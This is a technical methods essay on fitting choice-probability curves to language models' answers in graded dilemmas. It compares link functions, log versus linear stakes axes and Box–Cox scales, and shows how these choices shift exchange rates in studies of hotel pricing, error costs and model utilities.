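Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, explains where these units come from. In the random utility account, the chooser picks an option when value plus noise is positive, and the data show only the sign of that sum. Doubling both the value and the noise would change no answer, so the size of the noise cannot be estimated from the data and is fixed by convention for each link. The standard deviation of the noise is 1 for the probit, π/√3 (about 1.81) for the logistic, and about 1.28 for the complementary log-log, where the noise also has a nonzero mean. SAS's manual for its logistic regression software, *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, therefore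 advises users of the complementary log-log link to allow for a possible shift in location as well as a change of scale.

Koenker and Yoon compared several links in a model with more than one explanatory variable, using a teaching data set on factory workers with real characteristics and simulated quitting dates. The coefficient on a dexterity test was −0.053 with the probit link, −0.094 with the logistic, −0.125 with the cauchit, and −0.297 with a link based on Student's t distribution whose tail weight they estimated from the data. The coefficient on sex grew along with it, so the ratio of the two stayed between 5.1 and 5.6 in absolute value. But the fitted probabilities from the probit and Student links differed dramatically for many workers, even though the underlying scores were almost perfectly correlated.

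Changing the link can also change what a coefficient means. *Modeling Risks with Masked Causes and Variable Exposure*, a 2026 paper on medical risks, fits several links to data generated under the complementary log-log. The same coefficient is a log rate ratio under the complementary log-log link, a log odds ratio under the logistic link and a log risk ratio under a plain log link. The three estimates were close when events were rare, which is when the three ratios are nearly equal.

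The statisticians Claudia Czado and Thomas Santner recommended comparing estimated probabilities instead of coefficients, and *A New Class of Flexible Link Functions with Application to Species Co-occurrence* (Jiang, Dey and colleagues, 2013) follows their advice. In the confidence dilemma, the four curves are about equally steep at the 50% point. The choice probability rises there at a rate of 69 percentage points per tenfold increase in the loss for the logistic curve, 67 for the probit and 68 for each of the asymmetric links. The ratio between the stakes at choice probabilities of 80% and 20% would measure steepness equally well and is easier to explain.

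### Families with an adjustable shape

An analyst who does not want to commit to a link in advance can use the data to select one from a family. Such a family adds one or two shape parameters to a and b, and particular values of the shape parameters produce the standard links.

In 1981 Aranda-Ordaz proposed two families, one for symmetric and one for asymmetric departures from the logistic curve. Software documentation on the site Quantargo gives the formulas. Solved for the probability, the asymmetric one is

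P = 1 − (1 + φe^s)^(−1/φ)

Setting φ = 1 gives the logistic curve, and letting φ shrink to 0 gives the complementary log-log. Values between 0 and 1 give curves between these two, and values above 1 skew the curve in the opposite direction from the complementary log-log. In the confidence dilemma, the 50% point is $375 at φ = 0, $342 at φ = 0.5, $316 at φ = 1 and $279 at φ = 2. The parameter in the symmetric family changes both tails equally, so it would leave the 50% point at $316.

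Ross Prentice's 1976 family of curves has a shape parameter for each tail. When both equal 1, the curve is logistic, and when both grow without limit, it approaches the probit after rescaling. If only one grows, the limit is the log-log or the complementary log-log, depending on which. Fixing the upper-tail parameter at 1 leaves a logistic curve raised to a power, P = Λ(s)^ν, which *Generalized Beetles* applies to a well-known 1935 data set on poisoned beetles. With a power of one half, the price of a confidence would be $358, and as the power grows, the price falls toward the log-log's $267.

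Thérèse Stukel's family, from 1988, keeps the logistic function but bends the score before it goes in. Jiang and colleagues give the rule. For a positive score s, the bent score is

(e^(αs) − 1)/α if α > 0, s if α = 0, and −ln(1 − αs)/α if α < 0

and a second parameter does the same for negative scores. One parameter therefore shapes the curve above 50% and the other shapes it below. A score of zero stays at zero, so the simple formula −a/b still gives the 50% point, which is convenient for pricing. Setting the upper parameter to 0.5 and the lower to 0 makes the curve approach 1 faster and puts the price at $370. Jiang and colleagues note that Stukel's family comes close to many of the standard links, symmetric and asymmetric.

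Estimating the extra parameter takes more data, since with only two stakes levels every value of φ fits perfectly. Czado and Munk (1996) point out in *Noncanonical Links in Generalized Linear Models* that even with plenty of stakes levels, estimating the shape makes the other estimates less precise. Koenker and Yoon simulated a family with one parameter for skewness and one for tail weight, and estimated the skewness more precisely, partly because a change in slope can make up for a change in tail weight. This is fairly good news for estimating the 50% point, since skewness is what moves that point when the data straddle it.

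### What a wrong link does to the estimates

Collecting more data does not correct the error from a wrong link function. Hjort (1990), in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, showed that as the sample grows, a logistic fit converges to "least false" parameter values, which minimise a weighted average distance between the true curve and the fitted one. This average is taken over the stakes in the data, so the fitted values depend on which stakes the researcher tests.

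Suppose the true curve in the confidence dilemma is complementary log-log with its 50% point at $375, and a researcher fits a logistic curve to unlimited answers at two stakes. The fitted 50% point is $316 if the stakes are $100 and $1,000, $466 if they are $10 and $100, and $579 if they are $1,000 and $3,162. Two teams that chose different stakes could therefore study the same model with no sampling error and report 50% points that differ by more than 80%.

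Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved that when several variables affect the answer through a single weighted sum, a regression with the wrong link can still recover the weights up to a common multiplier, so the ratio of any two weights is correct in large samples. This could help with a dilemma that varies both the dollars lost and the number of people who lose them. The theorem requires a convex fitting criterion with a proper minimum, and variables drawn from a distribution in which the average of any weighted sum, given the true one, is a linear function of the true one. Normally distributed variables satisfy the second condition, but a hand-picked grid of stakes may not. With only one stake variable, there is no ratio to recover. The theorem also does not cover the intercept, which is needed to calculate the 50% point.

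Simulation results differ, in large part because researchers misspecified different parts of the model and measured different outcomes. *Generalized extreme value regression for binary response data* (2011) reports that Czado and Santner (1992) found that wrongly assuming a logistic link substantially increased the bias and mean squared error of both the coefficients and the predicted probabilities, in small samples and in the large-sample limit. *Regression models for binary data with scale mixtures of centered skew-normal link* (2024) attributes the bias in the coefficients to getting the link's skewness wrong.

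Cramer found much less cause for concern. He generated 100 samples of 3,000 observations with a true slope of 1, gave the noise four different distributions, and fitted a logistic model each time. The average estimated slope was 1.005 with logistic noise, 0.956 with normal noise, 1.028 with a heavy-tailed Student distribution, and 0.835 when the noise took just two values. The average effect of the variable on the probability changed much less, from 0.128 with logistic noise to 0.121 in the two-valued case. However, all four distributions were symmetric and about half the outcomes were positive. Symmetric links give similar results under those conditions anyway, so his results are weak evidence about skewed curves.

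Jiang and colleagues tested skewed links by simulating 2,000 yes-or-no outcomes that depended on one two-valued and one continuous variable. They measured how much the probability changed when each variable rose from 0 to 1. When the true link was complementary log-log, the estimated effect of the continuous variable was 2 percentage points with the correct link and 4 with the logistic. When the true link was log-log, the estimate was 13 points with the correct link, 16 with the logistic and 22 with the complementary log-log. In both cases, the estimated effect of the two-valued variable was the same under all three links. These figures come from one simulated data set per scenario, so small differences could be due to chance.

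Koenker and Yoon repeated their simulations 500 times, with 500 observations each, and measured errors in the fitted probabilities. When the true link was logistic, a logistic fit was off by 1.3 percentage points on average and a flexible fit by 1.7. With a strongly skewed, heavy-tailed true link, the logistic fit was off by 4.1 percentage points on average and 11.7 where the error was largest, compared with 2.0 and 6.9 for the flexible fit. With a mildly skewed link, the average error was 2.2 percentage points for the logistic fit and 1.8 for the flexible fit.

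Some reported biases arise partly because logistic and probit coefficients are on different scales. In a simulation in *Skewed link regression models for imbalanced binary response* (2020), where the true link was probit, the logistic coefficients deviated significantly from the true values. But logistic coefficients should be about 1.6 to 1.8 times as large as probit ones even when the two curves nearly coincide, so the deviation alone does not show that the logistic model predicted badly. *Estimating treatment effects with a unified semi-parametric difference-in-differences approach* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring bias in treatment effects. When a logistic link replaced the true probit link, the bias was generally 5% or less with at least 300 observations. It reached 10 to 20% for one average effect on an exponentiated outcome, where the largest values count most.

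Surveys that ask people whether they would pay a stated price for a public good are the closest human equivalent of a dilemma with stakes graded in dollars. *Generalized Estimation Methods for Non-i.i.d. Binary Data* compares the logistic with a broader model that includes several traditional ones, and concludes that the logistic distribution does not suit data from these surveys.

Czado and Munk argue that whether to replace the logistic link depends on the quantity of interest. They compared data on the age at which girls in Warsaw first menstruated with data on how many bottles people returned for different deposits. Switching to a better-fitting link changed the fitted probabilities by about the same small amount in both data sets. The odds changed much more in the Warsaw data, so they considered the new link necessary for anyone who needed the odds there, but unnecessary for the bottle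 data.

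## Should stakes be measured in their own units or in logarithms?

There is no conclusive general argument for either axis, but the choice of axis usually matters more than the choice of link. In the confidence dilemma, replacing the logistic link with the complementary log-log on a log axis raises the price of a confidence by less than a fifth, from $316 to $375. Switching to a linear axis with the logistic link raises it by 74%, to $550. The better scale also seems to differ between language models. In a study of hotel bookings, prices in dollars gave the better fit for about half of the models that responded to price, and logarithms of prices did for the other half.

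### Equal differences or equal ratios

In the linear logistic curve for the confidence dilemma, each extra $100 of loss adds 0.31 to the score, however large the loss already is. In the log version each doubling adds 0.83, so an extra dollar adds ten times as much at $100 as it does at $1,000. (The same choice arises when the stakes are numbers of people, and some analyses assume that utility grows with the logarithm of lives.)

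The size of the disagreement depends on how far apart the tested stakes are. With a symmetric link and rates such as 20% and 80%, the 50% point is midway between the two stakes, which means their ordinary average on a linear axis and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) on a log axis. If the higher stake is r times the lower one, the ordinary average exceeds the geometric mean by a factor of

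(√r + 1/√r) / 2

When the larger of two stakes is r times the smaller, their midpoint on a linear axis is (1 + r)/(2√r) times their midpoint on a logarithmic axis. This ratio is 1.06 when r is 2, 1.74 when r is 10 and about 5 when r is 100. A researcher whose stakes differ only by a factor of two can use either axis without much harm.

Logarithms have a clear advantage when the stake is a ratio. The dilemmas in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) vary the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed from 1:10 to 10:1. On a linear axis from 0.1 to 10, the even trade, 1:1, is only 9% of the way along, and inverting the ratio to lives sacrificed per life saved would change the curve's shape. On a log axis the even trade is in the middle, and inverting the ratio only reverses the curve's direction. Most of the models showed an S-shaped response when they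 read the dilemmas as text, although Llama 3.2 90B went only from about 10% at 1:10 to 60% at 10:1.

### Weber's law and Luce's ratio rule

People who favor the log axis often appeal to Weber's law. In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber found that the smallest change people notice in a weight is roughly a fixed fraction of that weight. Someone who can just tell 102 grams from 100 will need about 204 grams to notice a difference from 200. Gustav Fechner turned this into a scale of sensation by assuming that a small increase dx in a stimulus of size x adds dx/x to the sensation. Adding up the increases from x₀ to x gives ln(x/x₀), so sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

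Language models may represent numbers similarly. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that models' internal representations of numbers are unevenly spaced and compressed, resembling the logarithmic number line psychologists attribute to people. But like the work on number encoding described earlier, this finding concerns how models represent an amount, not how they weigh it against a secret, so Weber's law is little more than an analogy here.

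Luce's ratio rule leads to the log axis by a different route. It gives each option a positive strength and sets the probability of choosing an option equal to its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. Suppose the strength of sparing the third party a loss of x is xˢ, and write the fixed strength of keeping the confidence as kˢ. Then

P = xˢ / (xˢ + kˢ)

Dividing the top and bottom by xˢ gives

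P = 1 / (1 + (k/x)ˢ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(ln x − ln k)))

which is a logistic curve in ln x with slope s and its 50% point at k. In the confidence dilemma, k is $316 and s is 1.204 (the earlier slope of 2.773 per tenfold increase, divided by ln 10). At $1,000, the ratio x/k is 3.16, and 3.16 to the power 1.204 is 4, so P = 4/(4 + 1) = 80%, as it should be.

In *Consistent Aggregation of Simply Scalable Families of Choice Probabilities*, Aczél, Gilányi and colleagues characterize a version of Luce's model with exponents of this kind and inputs on ratio scales. A ratio scale has a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit, as money does. Converting dollars to cents multiplies both x and k by 100 and leaves P unchanged.

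The weak point is the assumption that strength is a power of the loss. If the strength is e^(bx) instead, and that of the confidence e^(bk), the same rule gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(x − k)))

which is a logistic curve on a linear axis. In the confidence dilemma the strength would double with every extra $225. That may sound far-fetched as a claim about strength, but an economist would describe the same formula as utility that rises in proportion to money, which sounds quite ordinary. Luce's axiom therefore supports the logistic link and leaves the axis open. Yellott (1977) explains that for paired comparisons the axiom is equivalent to Thurstone's theory with logistic differences in place of normal ones. Adams and Messick had already noted this in 1957, and had shown that the logistic is the only distribution for which it holds.

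### Zero stakes and the added constant

At a loss of $0, the linear logistic curve predicts that the model breaks the confidence in about 16% of its answers. It also predicts a rate of 9% at −$200, where secrecy would make the third party $200 richer. The log version predicts exactly 0% at $0 and is undefined for negative losses. Both predictions at $0 come from the choice of axis, since neither observed rate was measured near zero stakes.

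The 0% looks more sensible, because a model has no reason to betray a user to prevent a loss of nothing. However, models also favor options because of their position or wording, and those biases may remain when the stakes are zero. A plain log curve can't represent them there. A prompt with a loss of $0 would help to distinguish the two axes, but it is awkward to write, because there is no dilemma with nothing at stake on one side, and rewording the prompt to accommodate that may itself change the rate. The ratio rule has a similar gap at zero. Decision Science News points out that the rule applies to options with positive strength, while Luce's full axiom also covers options with zero strength.

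An analyst who does have data at zero cannot take the logarithm, and a common fix is to use log(x + c) for some small constant c. For stakes far above c this is almost the same as log x. For stakes far below c it is almost linear, because log(x + c) is then close to log c + x/c. The constant therefore slides the analysis from one axis toward the other. With a logistic link through the same two rates as before, the results are:

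| Constant added | 50% point | Predicted rate at $0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (log axis) | $316 | 0% |
| $1 | $317 | 0.1% |
| $10 | $323 | 1.2% |
| $100 | $369 | 7.5% |
| $1,000 | $483 | 14% |
| Linear axis | $550 | 16% |

Unlike k, the added constant c stays the same when the units change, so the choice of units affects the result. If the researcher records the losses in dollars, the log(1 + x) function in many statistical packages puts the price of a confidence at $317. If the researcher records them in thousands of dollars, the 1 stands for $1,000 and the price becomes $483. Anyone who uses an added constant should state it in dollars and check how the answer changes with a larger and a smaller one. The researcher can estimate c from rates at three or more stakes, but it then becomes a third unknown alongside a and b.

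### How the axis can imitate the link

A curve that is symmetric on a linear axis is skewed on a log axis, and vice versa. The linear logistic curve in the confidence dilemma passes through 20%, 50% and 80% at $100, $550 and $1,000, which are equally spaced in dollars. On a log axis, $550 lies 74% of the way from $100 to $1,000, so the curve appears to rise slowly from 0 and approach 1 quickly. An analyst who plotted the data only on a log axis might conclude that they need a complementary log-log link. The log-axis logistic curve reaches 50% only 24% of the way from $100 to $1,000 on a linear axis, so it looks skewed in the opposite direction.

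Suppose the researcher adds a third stake and finds that the model reveals the secret in half of its answers at $375. The complementary log-log curve on a plain log axis and a symmetric logistic curve on the scale log(x + $115) both pass through all three points. Between $100 and $1,000, the curves differ by about one percentage point. At $10, the complementary log-log curve gives 3% and the logistic curve gives 9%. At $0, they give 0% and 8%. Data inside the tested range would therefore hardly distinguish an asymmetric link from a shifted scale.

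Conclusions about whether the link is asymmetric or whether stakes act logarithmically each depend on the other choice, because the link and the stakes scale together determine the shape of the fitted curve. It is better to fix one of the two for reasons outside the data, such as needing a meaningful rate at zero stakes, and use the data to help choose the other.

### Power and Box–Cox scales

In 1961 the psychologist S. S. Stevens published a paper called "To Honor Fechner and Repeal His Law", in which he argued that sensation follows a power of the stimulus and not its logarithm. Power scales are useful here because they include the linear axis and come arbitrarily close to the log axis. The statisticians George Box and David Cox gave them a convenient form in 1964:

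g(x) = (x^λ − 1)/λ, with g(x) = ln x when λ = 0

When λ = 1, the transform (x^λ − 1)/λ gives the linear axis, apart from a constant that the intercept absorbs. The limit as λ approaches 0 is the logarithm, because x^λ equals exp(λ ln x), which is close to 1 + λ ln x when λ is small. Subtracting 1 and dividing by λ leaves ln x.

With rates of 20% and 80% and a symmetric link, the 50% point is the stake whose λ-th power is halfway between the λ-th powers of the two tested stakes:

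x₅₀ = ((100^λ + 1000^λ)/2)^(1/λ)

| λ | 50% point | Logistic prediction at $0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | $269 | 0% |
| 0 (log) | $316 | 0% |
| 0.25 | $372 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 (square root) | $433 | 6.5% |
| 0.75 | $494 | 12% |
| 1 (linear) | $550 | 16% |
| 2 | $711 | 20% |

Moving λ from 0 to 0.25 changes the price about as much as replacing the logistic link with the complementary log-log, and moving it to −0.25 has about the same effect as switching to the log-log. Many combinations of λ and a skewness parameter for the link will therefore fit about equally well if an analyst estimates both from the same few stakes. Every scale with a positive λ can handle a stake of zero, whereas the log scale needs an added constant.

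### Hotel prices

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) asked 28 language models to book hotel rooms in New York, using profiles of 179 real hotels with prices from $45 to $1,650 a night. Each model chose between hotels that differed in price, star rating, review score and other features. Kireyev then fitted a logistic model to the choices between two hotels, comparing f(price) for one hotel with f(price) for the other. The function f took one of three forms: the price in dollars, its logarithm, or a separate effect for each tenth of the price range, which lets the curve take any shape.

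Five models nearly always picked the hotel listed first, and two more did not respond meaningfully to price. For the remaining 21, Kireyev compared the linear and log forms using Akaike's information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Both forms have the same number of parameters, so the criterion favors the one that made the observed bookings more probable. Linear prices fit better for ten models, log prices fit better for ten, and the two tied for one.

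The linear form had its clearest advantage in the eight models most sensitive to price, which included GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The log form did better among models that responded more moderately to price. For these models, the same discount raises an expensive room's score by less than a cheap room's. Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, has a log-price coefficient of −0.40, so taking $50 off a $100 room adds 0.28 to the room's score, while taking $50 off an $800 room adds 0.03.

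The free-form estimates suggest that neither a linear nor a logarithmic price axis was quite right for several models. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B were indifferent to price up to about $200 but disfavored more expensive rooms above that. For the steepest, linear-fitting models, the free-form estimates stayed above both fitted curves at lower prices and dropped only at the highest prices. Such models become more sensitive to each additional dollar as prices rise, which would correspond to a λ above 1 on a Box–Cox scale. GPT-5.4 Nano slightly preferred the second-cheapest tenth of prices to the cheapest, perhaps because it took a very low price as a sign of poor quality. A power scale can't reproduce this pattern because it only rises or only falls with price.

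Using log prices instead of linear prices made little difference to the ranking of models. Kireyev calculated how much each of 20 models would pay for one extra point of review score. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.974, and no model moved more than three places. But the highest value was 31.4 times the lowest with linear prices and 15.6 times with log prices. Changing the prompt could matter even more for a single model. When Phi-4 Mini reasoned before choosing, its value for a review point fell from $1,020 to $147.

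This is good evidence that one axis will not suit every model, but hotel bookings differ from graded dilemmas in two ways. Both hotel options had a price, so the models could compare dollars with dollars. Kireyev also ran the models at temperature zero, so the spread in their choices came mostly from differences between hotels that the fitted model did not capture. In the confidence dilemma, the spread comes from repeated sampling of one question.

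### Amounts judged alone and together

A model's scale can also depend on what else is in the prompt. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing a sum between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They fitted a power function, βx^ρ, to the ratings, using separate values for gains and losses. An exponent ρ of 1 means doubling the money doubles the rating, and a smaller exponent means each extra pound changes the rating by less than the one before.

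When each amount appeared in its own prompt, the exponents for nine models ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. At 0.16, a typical exponent for GPT-5-nano in this condition, the model rates £12 less than twice as strongly as £0.20, which is one sixtieth of the money. Exponents this small are close to a logarithmic scale. Marks and Vollberg then gave two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, all the amounts in a single prompt, and the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, which is nearly linear. When the models rated the amounts one at a time with their earlier ratings in view, the exponents were between 0.34 and 0.56. The exponents followed the same order across conditions in a second study, which used percentage moves in stock prices.

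The cap on the rating scale may account for some of the curvature. Gemini 3 Flash gave gains of £2 or less an average of 76% of the available 50 points, which left little room to rate large gains higher. But the cap was the same in all three conditions, so it cannot by itself explain why the ratings became closer to linear when the amounts appeared together.

A forced choice always shows two options, so one might expect it to produce a nearly linear scale. Marks and Vollberg expected choices to resemble the comparative ratings more than the isolated ones, and they tested this with gambles. In the most useful ones for this purpose, the model could accept an even chance of winning G or losing L, or decline and get nothing. They fitted

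P(accept) = Λ( μ(G^α − wL^α)/2 )

where Λ is the logistic function, μ sets how consistent the choices are and w is the extra weight on losses. (Their full version allows different exponents for gains and losses.) When w is 1, the model is indifferent at G = L whatever the value of α. The exponent instead determines how the choice rate moves away from 50%. With α near 1 the log odds follow the difference between G and L in pounds, and with α near 0 they follow the ratio. This is the same distinction as the one between a linear and a log axis.

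The exponents for gains ranged from 0.22 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and those for losses from 0.22 to 0.91. Only Claude and Grok 4.3 were close to linear; the other seven models had gain exponents between 0.22 and 0.65. So including a second option in the prompt did not make every model's choices linear. If the confidence dilemma had a power scale with an exponent in this range, the price of a confidence would be between $366 and $543.

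In the same study, a curved value function also beat a linear one for eight of the nine models over all the gambles, including those with only gains or only losses, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. Some of that advantage may arise because the curved function can also fit a preference for sure things. When GPT-5-nano saw all the gambles in one list, the linear model was the best of those tested, but for Kimi K2.5 it remained far behind. In the stock-trading study, most choices followed expected value so consistently that they gave almost no information about the exponent. No model of monetary value fitted Llama 4 Maverick well, so its exponents mean little.

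In the confidence dilemma, each prompt pairs one sum of money with a promise. The model can compare the two options, but the promise is not measured in money, so it is unclear whether the model's scale would resemble the one from the isolated ratings or the one from the joint ratings. Researchers could test this by presenting the losses in separate prompts and then in a single list. Until then, teams that use different formats should not assume that the same axis suits both. Leaving earlier answers in the conversation may also change the scale, as it did for the ratings.

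An exponent fitted to small sums may not hold for large ones either. A power function implies the same curvature at every size of stake, but *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that models' attitudes to risk are inconsistent across financial stakes. It gives the example of someone who tests a model with $1,000 of investments and then puts it in charge of an entire retirement fund. The rating study used amounts only up to £12, so its exponents are weak evidence about losses of hundreds of dollars.

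Multiplying every payoff by the same number is another way to test whether only ratios matter. If so, choices should stay the same. If differences matter, a larger multiplier should push choices further from 50%. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) describes such an experiment with games in which players can cooperate. Changing the scale moved cooperation rates by up to 0.636 (for Grok), which rules out a rule based only on ratios. But the five models often moved in opposite directions in the same game, which a simple linear rule could explain only if they had started on opposite sides of 50%. Much of the change also came at multipliers of 1 or less, where a person would see no meaningful difference in the stakes. The models were probably reacting partly to the numerals themselves, so a researcher should keep the currency and the unit the same throughout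 a graded dilemma.

### Stakes that are not quantities

Some dilemmas raise the stakes through descriptions instead of numbers. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions from the World Values Survey, each set in a scenario with some mix of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. Each factor had five described levels, which the researchers coded as an intensity from 0 to 1. They converted the answers into scores on ten values, such as security and achievement, and modeled how far each score moved from its neutral baseline.

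Zhang and colleagues compared a straight line with a curve of the form χp − γp², where p is the intensity, χ the initial response and γ how much the response slows. The curve fit better for all ten values, raising R² (the share of variation explained) by between 0.06 and 0.43, with the largest gain for security. They interpret the slowdown as saturation, meaning that a value shifts steadily under moderate pressure and then shifts less as the pressure increases.

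That interpretation depends on the coding. Intensities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are equally spaced only because the researchers numbered them that way. If the fifth description is only slightly worse than the fourth, a model that responds in exact proportion to severity will seem to level off. Any response that only rises, or only falls, becomes a straight line if the analyst spaces the levels suitably, and taking logarithms of the codes would replace one arbitrary spacing with another. No spacing that keeps the levels in order can straighten a response that rises and then falls, so the reversals that Zhang and colleagues found in some of their value scores do not depend on the coding. Their outcome was a score from survey answers, not a choice probability, but trade-off curves have the same spacing problem.

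Suppose the confidence dilemma described the third party's loss in words, and the model revealed the secret in 30% of its answers when the person would lose a job and 70% when the person would lose a home. If the analyst codes these levels as 2 and 3, the 50% point is 2.5. If the codes are 2 and 5, it is 3.5. From either number we can learn only that the model goes from usually keeping the secret to usually revealing it somewhere between the two descriptions, and the slope adds no information beyond the two rates. It is simpler to report the rate at each level and name the two levels between which it crosses 50%.

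If the analysis needs a numerical scale, researchers can derive one from the model's own judgments, as Jaipersaud and Creager did for the goals and harms in their experiment. But those scales predicted the model's choices less well than free effects did, so the spacing that fits a model's judgments may not fit its choices.

Numerical ratings can hide the same problem. In their pain experiment, Keeling and colleagues used stakes from 1 to 10 and analyzed them on a linear axis. The prompt doesn't establish that going from pain level 2 to 4 is the same increase as going from 6 to 8, or that level 8 is twice as bad as level 4. The level at which a model switches is still a useful description of its behavior in that game. The slope is harder to interpret, because a sudden switch could mean that the model's choices are very sensitive to small differences in pain or that it treats two neighboring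 numbers as very different amounts of pain.

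## How do these choices change the exchange rate between two values?

The choice of curve can change an exchange rate several-fold, and can change which of two goods a model appears to favor. The confidence dilemma compares one secret with money. Researchers often want a more general rate, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. That rate depends on how two curves behave over a wide range of amounts. Wording can matter as much as the curve. In the best-known study, stating explicitly who would die cut some rates by a factor of about four.

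### The 50% point and the ratio of coefficients

The simplest exchange rate is the 50% point of a single graded dilemma. For the confidence dilemma, this is $316 on a log axis and $550 on a linear one. If the tested stakes fall on both sides of the 50% point, the curve only has to be accurate between them. But the result is the price of one secret and doesn't tell us the price of two secrets or a more serious one.

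When the options differ in several ways at once, researchers usually fit a choice model and divide one coefficient by another. Suppose a feature adds β to an option's score, and each extra dollar of price adds γ, which is negative. A price increase of w exactly cancels the feature when

β + γw = 0, so w = −β/γ

Economists call w the willingness to pay for the feature. With a single fixed good on a linear axis, w is the 50% point. Changing the link rescales both coefficients by about the same factor, so their ratio changes little, as it did in Koenker and Yoon's data on factory workers. The assumption that price acts linearly is a bigger concern than the choice of link.

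*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) used this method on hotel rooms in Hong Kong. Each model had to choose between two rooms on a user's behalf. The rooms differed in view, floor, access to the hotel club, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The researchers split the 480 possible rooms into 240 random pairs, ran the language models at temperature zero, and fitted a logistic model that was linear in price.

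They also standardized every attribute first, dividing it by its standard deviation, so the formula has to undo that:

w = −(β/σ_feature) / (γ/σ_price)

(The paper prints this without the minus sign, but its reported values include it.) For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the coefficients were 9.94 for club access and −13.25 for price. Dividing each by its feature's standard deviation, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no feature and HK$566 for price, shows that club access adds 19.88 to the score and each extra Hong Kong dollar subtracts 0.0234. The ratio is therefore HK$849.

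| Willingness to pay (HK$) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Harbor view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |

The human figures come from an earlier survey by Masiero and colleagues (2015), and Reusens and colleagues use them only to give a sense of scale.

Room prices in the experiment differed by at most HK$1,600. Llama's estimated values for club access and free cancellation are both above that, so they rely on extending the linear formula to price gaps the model never faced.

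Linear price also makes a feature worth the same amount in a cheap room as in an expensive one, whereas log price makes it worth a fixed percentage of the room's price. Suppose a log model gave the same estimate as the linear one, that Gemini would pay HK$849 (35%) more for club access on a HK$2,400 room. Under the log model, club access would then be worth HK$566 on a HK$1,600 room and HK$1,132 on a HK$3,200 room. Neither model is obviously more sensible. In Kireyev's experiment with New York hotels, linear price fitted better for about half of the language models that responded to price, and log price for the other half.

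A ratio of coefficients does have one advantage over a 50% point: it excludes position bias. Llama's score for whichever room came second was lower by 1.98. Dividing that by the price coefficient gives first place a value of about HK$960, nearly twice that of a harbor view. A 50% point from prompts in a single order would include that amount, but the coefficient ratio doesn't, because the bias stays in the constant. A bias this strong still casts doubt on how much the rooms' features influenced the model's choices.

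Willingness to pay is a ratio with the price coefficient in the denominator, so it becomes very large for every feature when price barely affects a model's choices. When Reusens and colleagues described the user as a business traveler whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's value for club access rose to HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. When the prompt also included three earlier choices of the more expensive room, the price coefficient turned positive and every willingness to pay came out negative, which the researchers rightly treat as a failure of the method. With a budget-conscious student as the user, Gemini always picked the cheaper room, which left no trade-off to estimate.

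### Turning comparison scores into ratios of worth

Some researchers skip stated amounts altogether and derive rates from comparisons. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, wanted to know how costly a wrong answer would be for each of 15,000 test questions, so that a benchmark could penalize a wrong drug dose more than a wrong algebra answer. They showed sets of four questions to several language models, which picked the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. A Bradley–Terry model turned these picks into a score η for each question, and the cost of an error became

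L = 2 · exp(η − median η)

The ratio of two costs is exp(η₁ − η₂). The costs ranged from 0.07 to 104.7, so the worst error counts nearly 1,500 times as much as the mildest.

The exponential comes from Luce's ratio rule, under which the odds of one item beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. In a Bradley–Terry model, those odds are the exponential of the difference in the items' scores, exp(η₁ − η₂), so if Luce's rule holds, this exponential is the ratio of their strengths. A Thurstone model uses the normal curve instead, so there would be no reason to take exponentials.

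Even if Luce's rule holds, strength here means a tendency to win comparisons, which need not be proportional to harm. In the confidence dilemma, the odds of revealing the secret are 4 to 1 at $1,000 and 1 to 4 at $100. Sparing $1,000 therefore has 16 times the strength of sparing $100, although it is only 10 times as much money. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares both odds, which raises the ratio to 256 but leaves the 50% point unchanged.

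The same applies to the costs in UtilityBench. If the judges had been less consistent, so that every score difference was half as large, the ratio between the worst and the mildest error would have been 38 instead of nearly 1,500. This affects the benchmark's advice. With its standard penalty of 2 for an unnecessary refusal, a model should answer only if its chance of being correct is at least

(L − 2) / (1 + L)

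The required confidence is 86% for a question with a cost of 20. Halving the score differences would lower the cost to 6.3 and the required confidence to 59%.

Lei and colleagues compared the costs with the judgments of 25 human annotators on 1,500 of the questions and found a rank correlation of 0.71. This is decent evidence about which errors are worse but no evidence about how much worse, because halving or doubling every score difference would leave the ranks, and so the correlation, unchanged. They acknowledge that the absolute unit is a modeling choice, and they set the median cost at 2 because people tend to weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. The spread of costs around that median depends on the exponential.

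### The Utility Engineering study

The most widely discussed exchange rates for language models come from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, first released in February 2025). They described two outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked a model to answer "A" or "B" for the state of the world it would prefer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. The 500 outcomes form about 125,000 possible pairs, so they chose around 9,000, concentrating on those that seemed most informative.

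They then fitted a Thurstonian model, the random utility model with normal noise, and gave each outcome x its own mean utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

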